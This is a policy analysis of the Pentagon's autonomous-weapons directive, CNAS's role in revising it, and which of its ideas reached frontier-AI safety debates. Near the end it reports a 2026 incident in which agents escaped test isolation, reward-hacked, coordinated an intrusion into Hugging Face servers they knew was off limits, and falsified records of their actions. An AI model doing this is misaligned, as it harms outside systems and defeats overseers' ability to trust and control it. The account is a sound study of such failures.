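| Carries only a supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at it | Review | Exempt |
| Carries the same gun, which keeps firing when nobody can supervise it | Review | Review |
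| Hunts soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles instead of radars | Review | Review |

An approved drone needs a new review if the Air Force changes its software, targets or surroundings so much that it falls outside the original approval. The directive doesn't clearly assign anyone to decide whether a change is that large. The working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service or agency asks. Program staff who wrongly considered a weapon exempt would have to record their reasoning, but the senior officials might never see it.

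### How critics responded in 2023

Most outside readers thought little had changed. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes arms control agreements, called the new version "remarkably similar to the first". It had grown from 15 pages to 24 and made an obscure review easier to follow, but it still forbade nothing. The experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) saw it as permission for weapon developers to go ahead.

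Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having rules but called them an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It also cited the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review by 2019. The services may not have tried to build weapons that required the review, may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions, or may have kept reviews secret. Even if no weapon went through it, the review may have had some effect by discouraging the services from proposing such weapons, but the public record can't show whether it did.

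### Did CNAS shape the revision?

The Pentagon would almost certainly have revised the directive without anyone from CNAS involved. In 2022, Horowitz referred in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* to the department's rules for updating directives, and this directive was almost ten years old. It still gave a reviewing role to an under secretary whose job Congress had since split in two, and it predated the 2020 AI principles and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

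According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon identifies early focus areas for autonomous weapons policy update*, Horowitz's team began with the outdated review process and the need to reflect new AI initiatives. Any other director would have had to begin with the same problems.

Horowitz described the work modestly. In an interview that CSIS quoted in 2022, he said the directive's basic approach "remains sound", and in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* he said one aim was to clarify the language for people inside and outside the Pentagon. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), he said the department saw no need to add cyber weapons because other policies cover them. Another official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change" in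 a news story carried by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology program. Officials had reason to play down the changes because they were telling allies and critics that American policy was steady, but a comparison of the old and new texts largely supports their description.

Some of the new wording resembles earlier CNAS publications, but the resemblances are weak evidence of influence. Work's principles of April 2021 would confine an autonomous weapon to an authorized area and time, and the 2023 directive adds area to the older limit on time. However, the Red Cross also called for limits on area and duration in May 2021. Scharre argued in 2016 that uncrewed vehicles might need to defend themselves, and the revision makes that easier to approve. But he was discussing vehicles that had lost contact, whereas the new exemption requires an operator who can intervene.

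The similarity in basic concepts is even weaker evidence of CNAS influence, because CNAS took those concepts from the directive. The directive already distinguished semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons in 2012, before CNAS had published anything on the subject. When Scharre and Horowitz explained those categories for CNAS in 2015, they were largely explaining a policy that Scharre had helped draft. They knew it unusually well, but they weren't disinterested judges of whether it was strict enough.

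Scharre's influence on the directive is therefore much easier to show than that of CNAS, which he joined afterwards. Horowitz probably affected how the 2023 version explains the policy, and perhaps which exemptions it contains. He also gained a continuing role, because the services must address their requests for review to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the job he then held. But Hicks made the final decision, and the revision contains little that only a CNAS author would have thought of. It doesn't include the most distinctive CNAS ideas, such as calculating aggregate damage potential or preferring human approval between shots.

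### The directive since 2025

The Trump administration's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and called for a review every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest known. The Pentagon may have finished an update without announcing it.

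According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story from June 2026, the Pentagon quietly approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April. The doctrine describes "human in the loop" systems as current practice and predicts a move toward systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. It also states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The doctrine guides planners and doesn't cancel the directive's review, but it suggests which way a rewrite might go.

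That June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter that a hurried update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing, fielded weapons sooner or left commanders less room for judgment.

Outside experts disagree about how much of the directive needs rewriting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The directive doesn't cover systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets can fall outside it, even if the officer who reviews the recommendations approves nearly all of them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. CSIS's wider definition would cover the systems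 most likely to lead operators to approve recommendations without using their own judgment, but it could also require three very busy officials to review a lot of ordinary planning software.

Congress might settle some of this by law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the directive's review process and human judgment standard into its draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the military keep records of how targets were selected. Read literally, the supervision rule would prohibit the hypothetical drone's jammed mode, which officials can approve under the directive. The committee otherwise largely endorsed autonomous weapons, so it may not have intended a rule that strict. The House committee's version is less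 specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate language would become law.

The Senate committee also wants a central record of failures and near misses, similar to the accident reporting Danzig had recommended. The committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against a realistic enemy. Hegseth had already halved that office's staff, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

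An October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office gives some idea of how the Pentagon's AI guidelines work in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different one of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten positions by February. The sample is too small to represent all 300 projects, some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the survey didn't examine the directive's senior review. Still, the 2023 directive relies on this same department to monitor every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, as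 it requires.

Hegseth has meanwhile changed who will buy and use these weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 30 he announced a command with "service-like authorities" to speed the adoption of drones across the military. The project's leaders want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

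The directive applies to every part of the department, so the new command would be subject to the review. But the 2023 text makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for submitting weapons for approval. It requires other combatant commands, which normally don't develop their own weapons, only to use weapons as approved. If the new command starts buying its own, the Pentagon will have to decide who submits them for review.

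## Which ideas carried over to the debate on frontier models?

Since 2023, much of the public debate about AI safety has been about frontier models and the few companies that build them. People warn that these companies are racing each other, that complex systems have accidents, and that humans must stay in control. CNAS authors had earlier given similar warnings about weapons, but the similarity doesn't prove that anyone got these ideas from CNAS.

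Three tests help show which ideas carried over. An idea passes the link test if a later work cites a CNAS author for it or shares an author with the CNAS work. It passes the meaning test if later writers use it in the same sense as the CNAS authors did. It passes the use test if a government or company has applied it in a decision or rule. If an idea passes only the meaning and use tests, it has been adopted, but there is no sign that CNAS contributed to that.

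| Idea | Link | Meaning | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological superiority doesn't bring safety | Yes, a quotation from Danzig | Nearly the same | None known |
| Race to the bottom on safety | Weak | Changed, from armed forces to companies | Yes, in one company's charter, which predates Scharre's article |
| Normal accidents | No, later writers cite Perrow | The same | None known |
| Flash war | No citation | The same | None known |
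| Confidence-building measures | Yes, citations and shared authors | Wider, because companies take part | Possibly, in a US–China channel |
| Limits on computing hardware | Yes, a shared author | Nearly the same | Yes, but not because of CNAS's arms control work |
| Human control of weapons | Yes, through Directive 3000.09 | Partly the same | Yes, in a Pentagon contract |
| Loss of control | Yes, in CNAS's own later work | Changed | Yes, in the newer sense |

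### The references in one influential paper

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers much of the same ground as the CNAS work. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. The paper sorts the dangers of advanced AI into malicious use, races, accidents inside organizations, and "rogue" AIs that pursue goals of their own. The chapters on races and accidents overlap most with the CNAS work, so a debt to CNAS should show up in their references.

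They draw most clearly on Danzig's *Technology Roulette*, which they quote on complex technologies, accidents and the limits of deterrence, under a heading about how technological superiority does not guarantee national security. They use it much as he did, although he was considering many technologies and they are arguing against a race that might end in human extinction.

They make little use of their other CNAS references. They cite Scharre's *Army of None* only for a definition of autonomous weapons. They cite Horowitz's 2010 book on how armed forces adopt new technology, which predates CNAS's work on autonomy. They also cite, presumably by mistake, a CNAS report by Danzig and others on the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to support a remark that computers are getting faster and people aren't.

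*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a "flash war" almost exactly as Scharre did, but the only work it cites in that passage is a finance paper on the 2010 flash crash. Its own example is MonsterMind, a National Security Agency program, leaked in 2014, that was meant to block cyberattacks automatically and might later have struck back without a person's approval. The paper also tells the Petrov story, and states more confidently than Scharre that a report to Petrov's superiors would have led to a Soviet counterstrike. The idea of a flash war may well have come from *Army of None*, which the paper cites, but by 2023 many other people were using the term.

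On accidents, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Perrow directly, and they cite an official inquiry for the repair tag that hid a warning light at Three Mile Island. They extend Perrow's argument by noting that nobody fully understands how a large neural network works, even after building it, whereas engineers understood the physics of a reactor. They conclude that organizations should concentrate on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes, rather than only trying to prevent accidents. This is close to Scharre's reasoning about damage potential, although they don't use his term.

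One of their examples illustrates the variable Scharre cared about most, which was how long a failure continues before someone intervenes. While tidying up some code, researchers at OpenAI accidentally flipped the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model. The model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The bug was trivial, but it did as much damage as it did because training ran overnight before anyone stopped it.

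### From rival armies to rival companies

Scharre described a race to the bottom on safety between armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one between companies, but they cite no CNAS work for it and use examples from business instead. Ford designed the Pinto in 25 months and put its gas tank where it could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out a new version of the 737 to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. When Microsoft launched its AI search engine in February 2023, its chief executive said a race had started that day, and within weeks the chatbot was threatening users.

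Companies face the problem Scharre described, in which whoever tests carefully falls behind, but the remedies are different. A national regulator can require the same tests of every company in its country, so that none loses by being careful, and courts can punish a company that sells something dangerous. No regulator or court has that power over the armed forces of the United States and China. That is why CNAS authors proposed voluntary measures between governments, and why Hendrycks and colleagues put safety regulation at the top of their list.

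The stakes are also higher in the newer version. Hendrycks and colleagues think that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They imagine leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction because holding back would mean a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Let *E* be the harm of extinction and *D* the harm of defeat, as these leaders see it. If they simply compare expected harms, they will go ahead when

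0.10 × *E* < 0.99 × *D*

which means when extinction seems less than about ten times as bad as defeat. Most people would say it is far worse than that. But a government that expects defeat to destroy it, and that cares about little else, might see hardly any difference.

Danzig's emphasis has shifted since 2018. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he urged the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster. AI can both find and repair flaws in software, so he thinks whoever first uses it this way will have a large but short-lived advantage. He also complained that AI companies worry about misuse of their models and give national security little attention. This doesn't strictly contradict *Technology Roulette*, which did not call for the United States to give up its lead, and some of the advantage comes from securing one's own systems. Still, the quotation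 in Hendrycks and colleagues, read alone, gives a misleading picture of what Danzig now recommends.

### Did AI safety researchers get there by themselves?

The debate on frontier models most likely developed its ideas about races and accidents independently of CNAS. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. At the time, CNAS had not yet published anything on autonomy.

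In their model, each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Suppose there are two teams, each knows how skilled the other is, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. Let *e* be the enmity between them. It is 0 if each would be just as happy for the other to succeed, and 1 if each thinks the other's success is as bad as a disaster. The most safety the leader can afford, before the other team would rather cut its own safety and overtake, is

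*Δ* / *e*

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so there is a 70 percent chance of disaster. If the enmity is only half as strong, the leader can afford 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

"Racing to the Precipice" also reports the surprising result that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which challenges the view that openness makes a race safer. Horowitz and Scharre mostly wanted states to be open about how they test their systems. That might avoid the problem, but in practice it is hard for a state to show a rival its tests without revealing its capabilities.

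Bostrom also discussed the flash crash in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, two years before Scharre's report on operational risk. In its charter of April 2018, a year before Scharre's *Killer Apps*, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

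The two groups knew each other. In February 2018 Scharre and Allen co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with 24 others, including Miles Brundage and two future co-founders of Anthropic, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. Brundage and Clark later served on the CNAS task force. But the report was about deliberate misuse, so it is better evidence of contact between people than of the transfer of any idea discussed here. The influence could also have run the other way, since Open Philanthropy was worried about catastrophic AI risks before it began funding CNAS work on the subject.

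### Confidence-building measures for language models

Independent discovery doesn't explain the next case. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on how to keep foundation models from causing international crises. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues published the results in August 2023 as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*.

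Two of the co-authors, Michael Depp and Bill Drexel, worked at CNAS, and Brundage was also connected to it. The report quotes Horowitz and Scharre's proposal for an international autonomous incidents agreement, draws on Horowitz's work with Lauren Kahn, and praises Directive 3000.09 for clarifying some of the Pentagon's procedures. Other co-authors came from Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, so people at several AI companies had worked with this material.

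The table sets the workshop's measures beside the nearest older idea from CNAS. The matching is approximate, because the report doesn't make it.

| Measure | What it involves | A difficulty the report admits | Nearest older CNAS idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Rival governments can ask whether a person or a machine caused an event | A government may not pick up the phone | Military-to-military talks |
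| Incident sharing | Developers and governments report failures and near misses | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident | Danzig's shared accident reporting |
| System cards | Developers publish a model's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders can't easily check them, and rivals may exaggerate or hide what a model can do | Openness about test procedures |
| Provenance records and watermarks | Content carries a sign that AI made it | Users can remove many watermarks, sometimes just by compressing the image | Marking drones to show their autonomy |
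| Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | Participants look for dangerous behavior together, or rehearse a crisis | These are hard to organize where trust is low | Unofficial expert talks |
| Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Laboratories pool examples of requests that a model should refuse | The examples cover only known dangers, and export rules restrict some of the information | Joint civilian safety research |

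In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues quote a researcher who attributed the refusal to a system in which the main impulse is to avoid blame for a mistake.

They also retell the *Vincennes* disaster of 1988, which Work had used to argue for better software. In their account, the commander of a nearby American ship, the *Sides*, correctly judged that the aircraft was civilian but didn't pass his assessment on because he believed the *Vincennes*' Aegis system was better than his own judgment. Better software might have saved the airliner, as Work suggested, but an officer who trusted the software less might also have saved it.

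The biggest change from the CNAS version is that private companies build most frontier models, so many of the measures depend on companies as well as governments. Shoker and colleagues also answer an old objection, that sharing test methods helps an opponent build better weapons. They argue that safety research is separate from performance research, so laboratories can share their safety research and keep their performance research private.

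Hendrycks and colleagues think safety and capabilities are much harder to separate. Training a model to please its users makes it produce less toxic language, but also makes it better at reasoning, planning and writing code, because users like capable assistants. If they are right, some of what laboratories share as safety research will help their rivals build more capable models. Training methods seem more likely to do this than lists of requests that a model should refuse.

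### The US–China incident channel

Three years later, the United States and China agreed to something that looks much like the workshop's first two measures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents when he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that AI was on the agenda of that month's consultations on economic and trade issues.

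The White House announced the channel on September 25, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' texts. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

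Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. He adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, so that it knows about them and can warn the other. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

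In a November speech, Bessent said the governments also expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But on November 17 the next round of talks had not yet taken place, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

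Some circumstantial evidence suggests a link with the earlier proposals. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure. The Institute for Security and Technology, which had a co-author on the 2023 workshop report, published a commentary on the plan in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026). Two foundations had paid for CNAS's unofficial talks on such measures in 2021, and Chinese experts took part in at least one of the projects. People who knew the earlier proposals were therefore close to the subject, but none of this shows that Bessent or his staff had read them, and neither government's announcement credits anyone.

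Officials could have thought of an AI channel without CNAS. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorized incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. An official who had just watched AI agents break into other people's computers could have applied that precedent to AI.

The channel also differs from the incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021, which would have set rules for how armed drones behave near each other. So far the channel only lets one government warn the other, and it came out of talks led by a finance minister. The armed forces have their own group, which met for the first time in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The American side gave no details of any agreement, so it isn't known whether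 the officers discussed autonomous weapons.

### What CNAS itself carried over

After ChatGPT made frontier models a political subject, the White House asked in May 2023 for advice on national priorities for AI. CNAS researchers replied in July with *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023). According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), they recommended support for technical safety research, risk assessments and evaluations around a model's release, and a role for regulators. The advice on evaluations resembles the older demand that the Pentagon test a weapon properly before fielding it. But a deputy secretary of defense can order the armed services to run tests, while a company can decline unless Congress passes a law requiring them.

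The same digest includes *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper that Tim Fist of CNAS wrote with Markus Anderljung and others, many of them from AI companies and research institutes. CNAS also kept working on its older subjects after it took up frontier models. The digest has pieces that could have appeared in 2019, among them a report on how military AI could destabilize relations between the United States and China, and an article that uses Petrov to argue for human control of nuclear weapons.

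*Catalyzing Crisis*, by Drexel and Caleb Withers, came out in June 2024 and does more to connect the two. They wanted national security officials to take catastrophic AI risks seriously without fixating on human extinction. They group the factors that determine those risks under four headings: new capabilities, technical safety problems, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the conditions in which developers work. The heading on complex systems reuses the argument about normal accidents, and the one on developers covers the pressure to cut corners in a race. CNAS's work on autonomous weapons had barely addressed the danger from new capabilities, such as help with making a biological weapon.

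The idea of regulating AI through hardware also carried over. In an October 2022 report on arms control, Scharre and Lamberth suggested that limits on specialized chips might be easier to enforce than limits on software. In 2024 Scharre published *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, which projects how much computing power future models will need and who will be able to afford it. The US government imposed its main controls on chip sales to China in the same month that the arms control report appeared, so the report can't have prompted them. Shoker and colleagues thought such controls would probably not be enough to prevent misuse, because better algorithms and open models reduce the need for scarce chips.

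The phrase "loss of control" carried over, but with a different meaning. Danzig used it for armed forces being unable to manage any technology they have built. CNAS now lists "misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems" among the risks it studies, and there the phrase refers to AI systems acting on their own in ways people can't correct. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the newer sense when it names loss of control as one of four systemic risks. An accident with a Patriot battery would be a loss of control in Danzig's sense, but not in the code's.

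### Anthropic, the Pentagon and autonomous weapons

The debates over military AI and frontier models overlapped in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI that July. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose.

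Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a public statement on February 26. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He did not oppose them in principle and said they might one day prove critical to national defense. But he said frontier models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

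Earlier that day the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written that the department had no interest in either use. It objected to a supplier dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, where early results were mixed.

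Amodei's definition is close to the one in Directive 3000.09 and CNAS's papers, and Scharre made the same argument about reliability in 2016. Amodei cited none of these sources, and he could have reached the argument independently, since language models' mistakes are easy to notice. He also left out Scharre's point that many copies of a system could make the same mistake at once, which would still apply if models became reliable enough to meet Amodei's objection.

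The directive entered the dispute through OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic and then published some of the wording. The contract bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and it cites the January 2023 directive's requirements for testing. Scharre had helped draft the policy and Horowitz's office had helped revise it, and it was now part of the terms for the military's use of a frontier model. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so the clause on autonomous weapons could forbid very little.

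## Which ideas did not carry over, and what was missing?

Much of the CNAS vocabulary is based on the assumption that a weapon has a narrow task and that a commander decides when and where to use it. A general-purpose model has millions of users who give it tasks its developer never thought of, so some of the most carefully developed CNAS ideas have not carried over from weapons to these models.

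### Rules for a machine with one job

Scharre and Horowitz's three classes of human control also describe how people use a language model. Someone who reads a chatbot's draft and decides whether to send it is in the loop. Someone who watches the same model edit files is on the loop, and someone who leaves it running overnight is out of the loop. Because the same model can be used in all three ways, its developer can't assign it to a class before release. A rule against leaving it unsupervised would have to apply to the users.

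Approval of every step is also much harder to arrange. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defenses. Even if it had covered the Patriot batteries in Iraq, which fired 11 times in the campaign, it would have delayed them by less than a minute in total.

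An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. If a million people each ran one, and each agent took 100 actions a day, reviewing every action for five seconds would take 500 million seconds a day, or full-time work for more than 17,000 reviewers. Users could approve their own agents' actions, but anyone who has to click "allow" a hundred times a day will probably stop reading the requests.

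Limits on time and area are harder to enforce on software agents than on missiles. Scharre thought in 2016 that militaries could lawfully use autonomous weapons in a few situations if they sufficiently restricted where and for how long the weapons operated. A missile's physical limits provide much of that restriction. A HARM runs out of flight time within minutes, even if its software is faulty. A software agent's area is the set of computers and accounts it can reach, and often only other software keeps it there, so an agent that finds a flaw in that software can enlarge its own area.

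The Pentagon's senior review of new weapons depends on knowing what a weapon is for. Three officials can judge a drone that attacks radars because its program managers can tell them which radars it will attack and under what conditions, but nobody could give them a similar list of uses for a chatbot.

A review before fielding may also come too late. A prototype weapon can do only limited harm on a test range, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

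The laws of war don't transfer because they govern armed conflict. They still apply when armed forces use a general-purpose model, and ARI cites press reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the Maduro raid in Venezuela and the campaign against Iran. But they don't help a company decide whether its model should answer a student's question about toxins, or help a business whose servers another company's agents have broken into in peacetime. Those cases fall under ordinary criminal and civil law.

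### Literal machines and badly chosen goals

CNAS authors and frontier-model researchers also tended to focus on different failures. Scharre wrote in 2016 that autonomous systems do "precisely what they are programmed to do", like an alarm clock set for p.m. instead of a.m. He called them brittle because they can perform well until a situation falls outside their programming and then fail badly. He thought a weapon would lack the common sense to ignore a radio order to attack friendly forces, which a soldier would suspect was an enemy trick.

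He discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, only in a footnote. He wrote that such a system might understand the wider situation but would bring "other potentially more serious challenges", and referred readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for these. Bostrom worried that a very capable system might pursue a goal its designers had specified badly, and might acquire resources or resist being switched off to help it reach that goal.

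Suppose a company tells an AI system to reduce the number of complaints it receives. A brittle system might delete a letter of praise because it contains the word "complaint". A system that pursues its goal in an unintended way might disconnect the complaints line, even if it could explain why the company wouldn't want that. More intelligence should help with the first problem but could make the second worse, because a more capable system can find more ways to meet its target.

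Scharre partly anticipated this. He wrote that more sophisticated systems would handle more situations but be harder to predict, and that systems that learn or act in swarms could behave in surprising ways. He defined failure as a system no longer behaving as its operator intends, which covers both of the company's problems. But most of his examples involve software or people misreading a situation, and he expected human common sense to supply what the machine lacked.

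He was more dismissive in Foreign Affairs (2019), writing that "there's no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from humans. Danzig also thought simple error was far more likely than a hostile military AI. Even so, he told Breaking Defense that AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which can't think, copy themselves or change the code that controls them.

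These views were common among defense analysts. Lewis wrote for CNA in 2018 that general AI was probably many decades away, if it was possible at all. He wanted governments to discuss it separately from the narrow AI that militaries were using, because the risks and timing were so different. That separation made sense for a missile battery in 2018, but it left little room for the systems that came next, which could do many kinds of work but still made mistakes that no sensible person would make.

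### The attack on Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 test both pictures. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in July its models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was running them with reduced safeguards at the time. According to Axios, the agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

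*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

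The trouble began when agents looked for ways to cheat, usually because mistakes in the test had given them impossible tasks. They were trying to get a passing score, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

This partly fits Scharre's account, because the test's designers hadn't foreseen what an agent would do with a task it couldn't complete. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Like the alarm clock, the training process was literal, rewarding what OpenAI measured even when that wasn't what OpenAI wanted.

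The agents adapted to obstacles and divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but they joined anyway. Some also tried to falsify records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. As far as the researchers could tell, the agents were trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

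A brittle weapon would attack a friendly aircraft because it could not tell that the aircraft was friendly. These agents went beyond their orders even though they could tell that Hugging Face was off limits. A better understanding of its situation is therefore not enough to keep a machine within its orders.

The agents' behavior also complicates Scharre's warning about common-mode failure. In his examples, every copy of a system has the same flaw from the start. These agents ran on several models, and about 500 of those on the message board did not join the attack. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage that a reader quoted under the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. But the agents weren't independent, because each could read what the others had found, and a plan spread from one to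 another.

The human supervisors did no better than Danzig would have expected. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The attack began two weeks later. The staff had the time, information and authority to intervene, so they failed because of poor judgment rather than a lack of speed.

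The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, though the investigators don't know why so many ended at once. This partly supports Scharre's advice to limit how long a machine can operate unsupervised. But the agent that started the message board had passed its research on to a newer one, which then coordinated much of the work, so ending each run on schedule won't stop a group of agents that pass information on to later ones.

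There are good reasons not to read too much into the agents' motives. The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they published. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. A model's written reasoning may also not fully explain its behavior. Even if that reasoning is taken at face value, the agents were aiming for a passing grade, which is far from the catastrophe Bostrom described.

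People still disagree about how serious the underlying problem is. OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A critic replied in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* that the company still wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic.

OpenAI can fix the causes if they were a few badly designed rewards and weak isolation. But if training agents to be persistent generally makes them more willing to cross limits, the problem will return with each more capable model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives some support to the second view, since it includes a heading stating that persistence "can amplify misalignment". One incident can't show how general the effect is, but it is enough to show that the brittle machine is an inadequate model of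 how AI agents fail.

### What the earlier work hardly covered

CNAS authors mostly wrote about governments and armed forces, with companies as suppliers. Danzig addressed his arguments to "the national security community", though he hoped they would be useful more widely. CNAS's task force had members from AI companies, but the main proposals were for states and militaries to carry out. In the Hugging Face incident, one private company built, tested and supervised the agents and another was the victim, so a hotline between navies or a promise by nuclear powers would have made no difference.

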